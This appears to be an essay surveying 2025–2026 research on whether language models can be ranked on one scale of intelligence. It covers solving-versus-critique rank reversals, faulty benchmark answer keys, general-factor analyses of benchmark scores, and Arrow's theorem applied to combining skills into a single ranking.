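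The stable ranking is less impressive than it looks, because people settled only 44 of the disputes over answers among the ranking's 1,897 contests. Most objections were also right. The panel unanimously upheld 566 and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld every objection would have done well. In one published example, an answerer confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator and admitted it in the debate. The other judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 ruled for the answerer and gave the admission as its reason.

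### Some reversals depend on the prompt

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares solving and critique more directly, using questions about sound recordings. The researchers collected 3,872 step-by-step solutions from six models and labelled each step right or wrong, with help from two other models and human reviewers. About 41% of the steps were wrong. They then asked 11 models to find the faulty steps.

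Models that were better at solving were again generally better at critique, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering and poor at critique, while two of Google's Gemma models were weaker at answering and better at critique. The table shows their critique scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows how often using the critic's judgments to choose among several models' solutions to the same question gave the right answer.

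| Critic | Score with examples | Score without examples | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 37.2 | 37.2 | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.1 | 41.1 | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 49.7 | 44.5 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.5 | 38.1 | 51.9% |

Without the examples, Gemma-4-E4B performs close to random and falls from eight points ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to three points behind. Its lead seems to come from learning the required standard from the examples, which is useful but not quite the same as being good at finding errors. Gemma-3n-E4B keeps a lead of 3.4 points, so that reversal may be real. Neither Gemma model was much use for choosing between answers, though, as all three critics picked the right one about 52% of the time.

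An older experiment shows the same sensitivity to prompts. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (February 2025), Sinha, Goel and colleagues tested models on 324 faulty programs from online programming contests. To refute a program, a model had to produce a valid input for which the program gave the wrong output. The researchers could check this automatically by running a correct program on the same input. For most of the models, they used contest ratings to estimate how many of the problems each model could solve.

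| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Refuted, plain prompt | Refuted, with examples | Refuted, shown a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |

The scores of 48.7% for solving and about 9% for refuting have no common scale, because the contest problems were taken as they came, while the researchers deliberately chose programs whose errors were hard to find. Half of these programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing, and the selection favoured programs that had passed every official test until a rival contestant broke them. The researchers also dropped any program that random inputs could break. The gap between the scores nevertheless attracted attention at the time as evidence that models were much worse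 at refuting than at solving.

The models rank in nearly the same order in the solving and refuting columns. The one exception with the plain prompt is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuted more programs than DeepSeek-V3 (about 15 against 8), although it was the weaker solver. When Sinha and colleagues also showed the models a correct program, DeepSeek-V3 led by about 12 to 7. Because the gap is only a few programs and reverses with the prompt, it is no evidence of a lasting difference in skill.

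The top two models also switched order in one setting. When the models could run code but saw no examples, DeepSeek-R1 refuted 8.6% of the programs and o3-mini refuted 6.8%. With examples, o3-mini led again, with 8.6% to DeepSeek-R1's 6.5%.

The last column of the table shows that seeing a correct program hardly helped o3-mini and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. A checker that works by solving the problem again should do far better once it has the solution. But in this task, having the solution wasn't enough, because the model still had to search for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The earlier section described this kind of critique as a form of generation.

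These refutation rates are outdated because they come from models of 2024 and early 2025. By July 2026, a newer model, Fable 5, had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Among more recent models, the reversal between Claude-Opus-4.8 and GLM-5.2 on mathematical proofs, described in the first section, is better supported.

### Faulty answer keys can create reversals

All of these studies assume that somebody knows which answers are right, and that assumption is no longer safe for the strongest models of 2026. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On three benchmarks built from published exercises and exams, they examined 152 such answers and found the model at fault in only four. In the other 148, the question or the official answer was faulty, or the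 grader had failed to recognise a correct answer.

One grading program gave GPT-5.6-Sol no marks for the tension in a rope because the model had written P/(3√6) instead of the official √6P/18, even though the two are equal.

Corrections changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. On that program's benchmark, PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol originally came last of three (26.5%), behind Fable 5 (39.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5%). After the corrections it came first with 90.2%, and it also led on the other five benchmarks. Someone comparing the original PHYBench scores with a critique test might have concluded that GPT-5.6-Sol was a poor solver and a good critic.

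The new ranking may slightly favour GPT-5.6-Sol. On four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions on which all of its attempts had been marked wrong, so removing the flawed ones removed questions that had counted against GPT-5.6-Sol in particular. The order of the other two models still depends on the benchmark after the corrections, so solving physics problems may not give a single ranking either. Gemini 3.1 Pro is two or three points ahead of Fable 5 on each of the benchmarks built from published material, while Fable 5 is at least seven points ahead on each of the three that experts wrote from scratch.

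Faulty keys distort critique scores even more. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 out of 100 questions. A strong solver answers those four correctly and makes only two real mistakes on the rest, so the key marks six of its answers wrong. A perfect checker would reject only the two real mistakes, and its recorded rejection rate would be 33%. Now suppose a weak solver gets half of the questions right, including two of the four with faulty keys. The key marks 52 of its answers wrong, of which 50 really are, so the same checker would score 96%.

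This could explain part of the fall from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues found when Qwen2.5-72B checked a stronger model's work. They compared checkers on problems where every solver had at least one answer marked wrong, and a problem with a faulty key is very likely to meet that condition. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because weak models' answers did contain more obvious faults. But critique scores on the work of today's strongest solvers cannot support a ranking until experts have checked the answer keys.

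### Models catch inserted errors but rarely their own

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and let each model continue.

Three of the models, all versions of DeepSeek-R1, openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time on school-level word problems. Their reasoning usually carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, yet in 55% to 78% of cases the final answer, written just after that conclusion, was correct. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in its reasoning much more often, 43% of the time on the word problems and 82% on harder ones.

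The models rarely recovered from their own errors. Phan and colleagues give a recovery rate of 1.9% for the smallest R1 model on the original word problems, but this is a share of all the problems, including those where its reasoning was right. Its reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of the problems, and it recovered on about one in nine of those. The other three models recovered on between one in twenty and one in ten of the problems where their reasoning was wrong.

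One reason for the difference is the choice of problems. The smallest R1 model normally gets 84% of the word problems right, so most of the inserted errors were in problems it could solve. Its own errors are concentrated in the remaining 16%. Similarly, a student is more likely to recover from miscopying a digit in an easy sum than from misunderstanding the question.

Inserted errors also differ from a model's own. A model that would normally write 7 after "3 + 4 =" gives 6 a low probability, which is a good sign that an inserted 6 is wrong. Its own mistakes were probable enough for it to write, and it will often rate them as probable again when it checks. The models still recovered from inserted errors when the researchers hid the original question, so they weren't simply starting again from the question.

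Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by taking a model's rare mistakes on problems it usually solves and inserting them into its other attempts at the same problems. If the model caught these mistakes as often as it catches errors like 3 + 4 = 6, its failure to catch its own errors would mostly reflect how hard the problems are.

Phan and colleagues also found signs that the models can detect errors better than they normally do. They recorded the models' internal activity during final answers that followed an inserted error, and subtracted the average activity during ordinary final answers. The difference is a list of numbers, v. They then changed the activity h to h + αv while the model was working. The models identified mistakes better when α was positive and worse when it was negative. The students who judged proofs better in an interview than on first reading had similar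 untapped ability.

Stronger models can also have this weakness. In the audio experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared how well critics judged their own solutions and those of other models. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics after Gemini-3-Flash, had the largest drops when judging their own work. Two weaker critics, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, judged their own work better than other models' work. Ranking critics by self-checking would therefore understate the ability of some of the best.

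A different model can help even when it isn't much better. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprising a second model found the answer. Their measure is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p_t),

where T is the number of words or word pieces in the answer and p_t is the probability that the second model gives to piece t. In their example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year in which the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer a low probability, which is a warning that it may be wrong (the correct year is 1941).

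To score this method, the researchers measured how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise scored 73% on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The score didn't depend noticeably on how much better the second model was at the test. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B's surprise scored 90%, while OLMo-7B's own uncertainty scored 50%.

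This supports the idea that a checker's main advantage is making different mistakes. It is weaker evidence that a worse solver can be the better critic, because Gorbett and Jana always used a second model of about the same size as the first or larger. The method also works better in some settings than others. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a relevant passage in front of it, its own uncertainty predicted its errors better than Qwen2.5-7B's surprise did. The method is also verification rather than critique, because a high surprise score doesn't identify the mistake.

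### A correct objection may change nothing

In a team of models, finding an error is useful only if one of them acts on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team, a pipeline and a discussion, on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the pipeline, one agent planned, another wrote the answer and a third reviewed it. In the discussion, three agents worked on a shared draft, and all had to approve it before submission. Every agent in both teams ran on gpt-oss-120b.

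| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful warnings that led to a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair after a review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline gave more reliable warnings and the discussion solved more problems, which looks like a rank reversal if we treat each team as an agent. But the pipeline isn't necessarily the better critic, because the reliability of warnings reflects only false alarms. A reviewer that flags an error only when it is certain will score well even if it misses most errors. The discussion also generated about 50% more text per problem, which may explain some of its lead in solving.

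The pipeline's larger problem was that two thirds of the useful warnings made no difference to the next answer. When Yang and colleagues required the agent that wrote the answers to acknowledge each criticism, the pipeline solved fewer problems. Putting the reviewer's comments directly into the text the agent was working from helped somewhat, but didn't fully solve the problem.

Both arrangements used the same model, so differences between models can't explain these results. The model's warnings were right 86% of the time in one arrangement and 64% in the other, so a single model's accuracy as a critic can vary between arrangements.

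## If one factor explains most benchmark scores, is one ranking enough?

Several of the reversals described so far are small, and most involve two skills and a few agents. People who believe in a single ordering can reply that these are exceptions to a strong rule, because agents that do well on one mental test usually do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different tests correlate positively, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, explains why.

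*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises what psychologists have found since. The pattern holds across many populations and cultures. Values of g from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A person's g also predicts education, job performance and health.

Height works in a similar way. Some people have longer legs than others who are taller overall, and this doesn't stop anyone from ranking people by height. If finding answers and finding errors are related like leg length and torso length, a single ordering of intelligence could survive plenty of rank reversals. (Leg and torso lengths do add up to height without anybody having to choose weights, a problem for the next section.)

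### How a table of correlations becomes a factor

Suppose many people take four tests, and their scores correlate as in this invented table.

| | Algebra | Vocabulary | Chess puzzles | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Chess puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Proofreading | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce such a table. One is enough here, because we can give algebra the number 0.9, vocabulary 0.8, chess puzzles 0.7 and proofreading 0.6, and the product of any two of these numbers is the correlation between those tests. The numbers are called loadings, and each is the correlation between a test and the hidden factor. A single factor can't fit every table. If chess puzzles and proofreading correlated at 0.7 and nothing else changed, we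 would need a second one.

Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for algebra and 36% for proofreading. The average over the four tests is 57.5%. Principal component analysis, a related method, gives 67% for the same table because it also counts some variation unique to individual tests, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable. According to Krakauer, the first principal component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

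### The factor is even larger in language models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's loading on that factor was between 0.77, for the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.94, for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

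Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores on twelve benchmarks across 96 model configurations, counting the same model with two reasoning settings as two configurations. The two results aren't independent, because both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis and share many benchmarks.

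Both studies compared the real scores with random numbers to determine how many factors to keep. In Zhu's data, the first component had a size of 9.53, while the largest in random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce, so the test supported only one factor.

Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the average did better with two of the four prediction methods. A model's average score therefore predicts its score on another benchmark fairly well.

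The research group Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

This is the same kind of curve that Marro and colleagues used for their ratings. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Because all benchmark difficulties are on the same scale, the method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark.

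Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses 59 benchmarks and ranks 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test.

The method assumes that one number captures a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was the simplest to try first. Like an Elo table, the method produces a single ranking whether or not a single ability exists, so the evidence for a single ordering is how well the method predicts scores.

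### The second dimension is "Claudiness"

The prediction errors are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined a second component, which captures some of the variation in scores that the main dimension leaves unexplained. Models score high on this component if they are good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at understanding video and at research-level mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

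This second component is of borderline statistical significance. The first component explained half of the variance here. This doesn't contradict the 75% and 79% above, because Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and games, and estimated many missing scores.

Later results make it harder to dismiss "Claudiness" as noise. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores each model separately in areas such as mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's relative strength in software has lasted through most generations of the model. Random error wouldn't keep raising the same company's scores in the same subject. The weakness in mathematics may be going away, though, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general scores.

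### A general factor doesn't require a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another possible explanation for positive correlations between tests. Suppose people have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. With ten such tests, the first principal component explains about 73% of the variance, even though nobody has a general ability.

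Epoch AI describes two possibilities for language models that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on software and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at mathematics.

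Release dates give some support to this second explanation. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the share may not have fallen at all. Newer models are also more capable, so removing the effect of date removes some real differences in ability.

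If the single factor reflects something deep about ability, better solvers will keep becoming better critics. If it is contingent on how developers train models, that will continue only while they train for both skills. The small models that learned to solve problems without getting much better at judging solutions suggest that better solvers won't necessarily be better critics.

### How often do two rankings disagree?

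A large factor also leaves room for more reversals than most people would expect. Suppose two skills have the usual bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of r. If we pick two agents at random, the probability that one is better at the first skill and the other at the second is

arccos(r) / π.

To see why, we can draw each skill as an arrow, where the cosine of the angle between the two arrows is r. The difference between two random agents, the first minus the second, is a third arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction. The first agent is better at a skill if this third arrow points less than 90 degrees away from that skill's arrow. The agents' order differs between the two skills only if the third arrow falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the skills, so the probability of a different order is that angle divided by 180 degrees.

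| Correlation between the skills | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.69 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

The third row matches the correlation that Marro and colleagues found between models' ratings for answering questions and for setting them. In their data, the two ratings did indeed rank about a quarter of the pairs of models in opposite orders.

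If one factor explains 75% of the variance in every benchmark and nothing else links them, the benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.75. By the formula, any two of them then rank 23% of pairs in opposite orders. Each benchmark correlates with the factor at √0.75, or 0.87, so even a perfect measurement of the factor would order one pair in six differently from any particular benchmark.

### Reversals are most common between near-equals

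These percentages are for pairs picked at random, many of which are as easy to rank as the chess masters and novices were. People usually want to compare models that are about equally good, and for those pairs a general factor helps much less.

Suppose each of two skills is the sum of a shared part, with a variance of 0.9, and a separate part of its own, with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between the skills is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9, and in 14% of pairs of agents, the one that is better at one skill is worse at the other. If we compare only agents of similar overall strength, so that the variance of the shared part falls to 0.09, the correlation drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1), or 0.47, and the share of such pairs rises to 34%. It rises only because we have removed the comparisons between agents of very different overall strength.

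How often two agents rank in opposite orders on the two skills depends heavily on the size of the lead one has in the shared part. Each skill has a standard deviation of 1 across all agents. If one agent leads by 1, the orders differ only 2.5% of the time. This rises to 23% with a lead of 0.5 and 44% with a lead of 0.2, not far from the 50% for agents with no lead.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span many years, such as one that covers 2019 to 2025. But Ho and colleagues estimated that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the whole top ten was separated by about four months of progress. A single ranking is least informative about these models, which are the ones buyers and regulators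 care about most.

### Has the factor weakened over time?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already peaked. The first principal component explained 92% of the variance in five benchmarks for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% for seven models released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to AI companies beginning to specialise, for instance by training models for code or for long chains of reasoning. A later figure of 64% comes from only four models and four benchmarks, too few for a statistical test.

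The fall from 92% to 77% could also have happened because the later models were closer in overall strength, as in the near-equals calculation. When five benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, so 92% corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 and 77% to one of 0.71. In the example above, cutting the variance of the shared part from 0.9 to 0.25 would produce the same drop. That only requires the later models to be about half as spread out in overall strength as the earlier ones. This is quite plausible, because the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. Average scores had also risen from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for models to differ.

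Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, after removing the main component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. We would expect negative correlations even if models weren't giving up one ability to gain another, because the main component in these data is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks. Once we subtract a model's average, what remains must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

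Some specialisation is probably real, as the Claude models show. But Zhu's 79.4%, from a July 2026 snapshot, gives no sign that the factor has kept shrinking since 2024, although the benchmarks differ.

### These benchmarks hardly test critique

None of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed tests whether a model can find errors in somebody else's answer. They test science questions, mathematics, programming, following instructions, reading long documents and completing tasks with tools. The twelve in Zhu's study are of the same kinds. The closest to a test of critique is AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts marks for made-up answers and so favours models that can detect gaps in their own knowledge.

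The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used come slightly closer to testing whether a model can find errors. A few of the older ones, such as Adversarial NLI, test whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short text, which is a simple form of verification. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software. A model has to locate the fault first, but it gets no credit for that if its repair fails. None of the 38 tests whether a model can identify the false step in a proof or the flaw in a plan.

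Adding one critique test to such a set would barely change the factor, whatever the result. Suppose ten tests of generation correlate with one another at 0.75, so that the first principal component explains 77.5% of the variance. If we add a critique test that is unrelated to the other ten, the first component still explains 70.5%. The critique test forms a separate component with a size of 1, well below the threshold of 1.57 in Zhu's comparison with random data, so the usual procedure would again yield a single factor. Yet half of all pairs of models would be ranked one way on generation and the opposite way on critique.

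Haznitrama and colleagues may have found such a test. They gave ten models visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer the pattern in a grid of shapes with one cell missing. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, though, the true correlation could be from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Critique is probably fairly closely related to generation, since Zhou and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between solving and checking on problems of medium difficulty. A critique test would therefore probably load on the general factor, though how heavily is unclear for models of similar strength. The existing factor shows that models better at producing one kind of answer are usually better at producing others. To find out whether the same ranking holds for critique, researchers would need to include several critique tests, covering proofs, programs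 and plans, for example, so that critique could show up as a second factor if it is one.

### Which reversals are noise?

Defenders of a single ordering can also reasonably argue that many reversals come from measurement error. Suppose each of two tests correlates with a repeat of itself at 0.9. Even if both measure the same ability, their scores will correlate at only 0.9, and 14% of pairs will be in opposite orders on the two tests. In general, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' repeat correlations. Correcting the 0.69 above for tests this reliable would raise it to 0.77, which still leaves 22% of pairs in opposite orders.

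Language models' scores can be much less reliable than this. Haznitrama and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an easy visual memory task three times under identical conditions. Its average score was 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Differences in settings can also look like differences in skill. The same researchers gave models 200 puzzles made of letters and symbols, once with eight options to choose from and once with a blank to fill in. Grok 4 Fast beat GPT-5 at choosing the answer, 69% to 54%, but GPT-5 did better at writing it, 60.5% to 55.5%. This reversal may not show that recognising a right answer and producing one are different skills, because GPT-5's lead is only about one standard error and the researchers had switched off Grok's reasoning. Switching off reasoning tended to raise multiple-choice scores.

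Testing the same models again with fresh questions can separate real reversals from noise. If model A led at solving and model B led at critique, but a single ability drives both scores, the abler model has at least an even chance of leading on each new test. The same reversal is most likely to recur when the abler model is certain to lead on one test and has only an even chance of leading on the other, so it will recur at most half the time. If the two tests are equally precise, it will recur at most a quarter of the time. A real reversal will recur nearly every time if the tests are long enough.

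The tests would need to be fairly long. GLM-5.2 caught 58% of the invalid proofs in the first section's example and Claude-Opus-4.8 caught 47%. If each model judged a separate sample, each would need about 160 invalid proofs for that 11-point gap to reach two standard errors, and a gap half as large would take four times as many. Fewer might be enough if both judged the same proofs. The new tests should also vary the prompt, since Gemma-4-E4B's lead as a critic disappeared when researchers removed the worked examples. They should report acceptance rates for correct answers too, because retesting alone can't show whether a model is skilled or just strict.

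## Can separate skills be combined into one ranking without an arbitrary choice?

Suppose researchers retest A and B on long, new tests, and A still solves 80 out of 100 problems and finds 50 out of 100 errors, while B still solves 60 and finds 75. Anyone who wants to rank them now has to combine the two scores.

The obvious method is a weighted average. If generation has a weight of w and critique has the remaining 1 − w, A comes out ahead when

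80w + 50(1 − w) > 60w + 75(1 − w),

which means that w has to be above 5/9, or about 0.56. With equal weights, B wins by 67.5 to 65.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on what is in the tests. Suppose the examiners add 100 errors so obvious that both agents find all of them. A has now found 150 of 200 errors (75%) and B has found 175 (87.5%). Neither agent has changed, but with equal weights A now wins by about 78 to 74, and it stays ahead as long as generation's weight is above 0.38. The added errors halve the gap between the critique scores, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight of critique.

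Dividing each score by the test's standard deviation still leaves an arbitrary choice, because the ranking then depends on who else took the tests. Suppose A scores 20 points higher on generation and B scores 25 points higher on critique. If the standard deviations are 20 for generation and 10 for critique, A leads by 1 standard deviation and B by 2.5, so B has the higher total. In another group, where they are 10 and 25, A leads by 2 and B by 1, so A has the higher total. Weights taken from the general factor would depend on which tests the researchers had included.

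### How many ways of combining the skills does the word allow?

D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat "intelligent", like "healthy" and "athletic", as a word whose use depends on several dimensions. An aggregation rule takes everybody's scores on those dimensions and returns an overall ranking. The context of use excludes some of these rules and leaves others admissible. "A is more intelligent than B" is definitely true if every admissible rule ranks A above B and definitely false if none does. If the admissible rules disagree, it is neither.

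The answer depends on how many rules for combining the skills are admissible. If there are none, it makes no sense to talk about overall intelligence, only about intelligence in a particular respect. If there is exactly one, every comparison has a precise answer. If there are several, some comparisons are vague, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this case is the most likely.

Some simple rules for combining skills fail. The linguist Galit Sassoon suggested that "intelligent" works by counting the dimensions on which somebody reaches a certain standard. If the standard is 70, A and C reach it only on generation, and B reaches it only on critique. All three would be equally intelligent, although C, who scores 85 on generation and 60 on critique, is better than A at both skills. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject the rule for this reason.

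### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' preferences into one ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to words like "intelligent" by replacing voters with dimensions, which here are the separate skills. If there are at least three agents to rank, and finitely many agents and skills, no aggregation rule meets all six of these conditions.

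| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinal scales without comparability | Only the order of the agents on each skill matters, so changing one skill's scores without changing their order leaves the overall ranking the same |
| Weak ordering | The overall ranking is transitive and complete |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a ranking for every possible set of scores |
| Weak Pareto | An agent that is better at every skill ranks higher overall |
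| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two agents depends only on those two agents' scores |
| Non-dictatorship | No skill is such that the agent who is better at it always ranks higher overall |

Independence is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a leaderboard ranks agents by their average position on two tests, generation and critique. The order is C, A, B on generation and B, C, A on critique, so the averages are 1.5 for C, 2 for B and 2.5 for A. If C got worse and came last on both tests, A and B would tie at 1.5, although neither had changed.

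To prove this for two skills, suppose a rule meets the first five conditions and ranks A at least as high as B. Add an agent, G, who scores 55 on generation and 70 on critique. B is better than G at both skills, so the rule ranks B above G, and therefore A above G, even though G is a better critic than A. Since the rule can use only the order of these two agents on each skill, it has to rank A above G whenever A is the better generator, however much better G is at critique. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that the better generator always ranks higher. If the rule had ranked B above A, the better critic would always rank higher.

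A ranking of intelligence must therefore break at least one of the conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider weak Pareto almost beyond dispute, and they find independence and non-dictatorship plausible for most such words. They note that a rule might not need to cover unrealistic combinations, such as superb verbal intelligence with terrible spatial reasoning. But impossibility theorems also hold for many narrower sets of combinations, and combinations like those of A and B do occur, as they did with GLM-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.8 on mathematical proofs.

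### Giving up completeness or transitivity

One solution is to leave some pairs of agents unranked and say that one agent is more intelligent than another only if it dominates the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof by the economist John Weymark that this is the only transitive rule that uses only the order on each skill, meets the domain and independence conditions, always ranks a dominant agent higher, and treats all skills alike.

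The last condition is hard to justify here. Voters should count equally because that is fair to them, but this reason doesn't apply to skills, and some skills may matter more to intelligence than others. Dominance also leaves too many pairs unranked. An agent that solves 99 problems and finds 74 errors would be unranked against B, who solves 60 and finds 75, though few people would hesitate to rank the first agent higher.

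A less extreme rule, in the spirit of the economist Amartya Sen, ranks one agent above another when it scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Suppose everyone accepts that generation's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.7. C then ranks above B, because C's weighted average is higher whenever that weight is above 0.375. A and B remain unranked because their order changes at 0.56, which is inside the range. This rule gives a much fuller ranking than dominance does, but somebody has to choose the range.

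The other way to break the weak-ordering condition is to give up transitivity and use majority rule, so that the agent who is better at more of the skills ranks higher. Suppose C is best at generation, followed by A and then B, while B is best at critique, followed by C and then A. With only these two skills, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C beats A. Now add a third skill, planning, at which A is best, B second and C worst. A beats B on generation and planning, B beats C on critique and planning, and C beats A on generation and critique. This is a cycle like the one among the three Go programs, but it comes from the majority rule rather than from the results of games.

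A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, accept that "better than" can form a cycle, where A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. For intelligence, this seems to give up too much. A cycle isn't a ranking, so abandoning transitivity means abandoning the single ordering that the rule was meant to provide.

### Treating the scores as comparable

D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to drop the condition that only the order on each skill matters. If a difference of one point on generation can be compared with a difference of one point on critique, weighted sums with any positive weights meet all the remaining conditions. The theorem then no longer rules out every ranking, but it gives no basis for choosing between a weight of 0.5, which ranks B above A, and one of 0.6, which ranks A above B.

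Multiplying the scores avoids comparing points across skills. A gets 80 × 50 = 4,000 and B gets 60 × 75 = 4,500, and B would still win if one test were marked out of 1,000, because both products would grow by the same factor. But a product requires each score to have a meaningful zero, and skills may have more than one. If the examiners count failures instead of successes, A leaves 20 problems unsolved and misses 50 errors, while B leaves 40 unsolved and misses 25, so they tie at 1,000. Products also need weights, in the form of exponents, and a larger exponent on one score makes that skill count for more.

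Different skills may be measured on different kinds of scales. Suppose researchers measure generation by an Elo rating, where only differences between ratings are meaningful, and critique by asking an expert to rank the agents' reports by quality. To rank the agents on both skills together, the researchers would have to combine a difference of 100 points with the difference between second and third place.

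Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to rule out a non-arbitrary combined ranking. The theorem assumes that the dimensions fall into at least two groups and that scores can't be compared across groups. It keeps most of Arrow's conditions and adds two more. Agents with identical scores on every dimension must rank equally, and very small changes in the scores must never overturn a strict ranking. Under these conditions, one group of dimensions determines the whole ranking, and the others don't even break ties.

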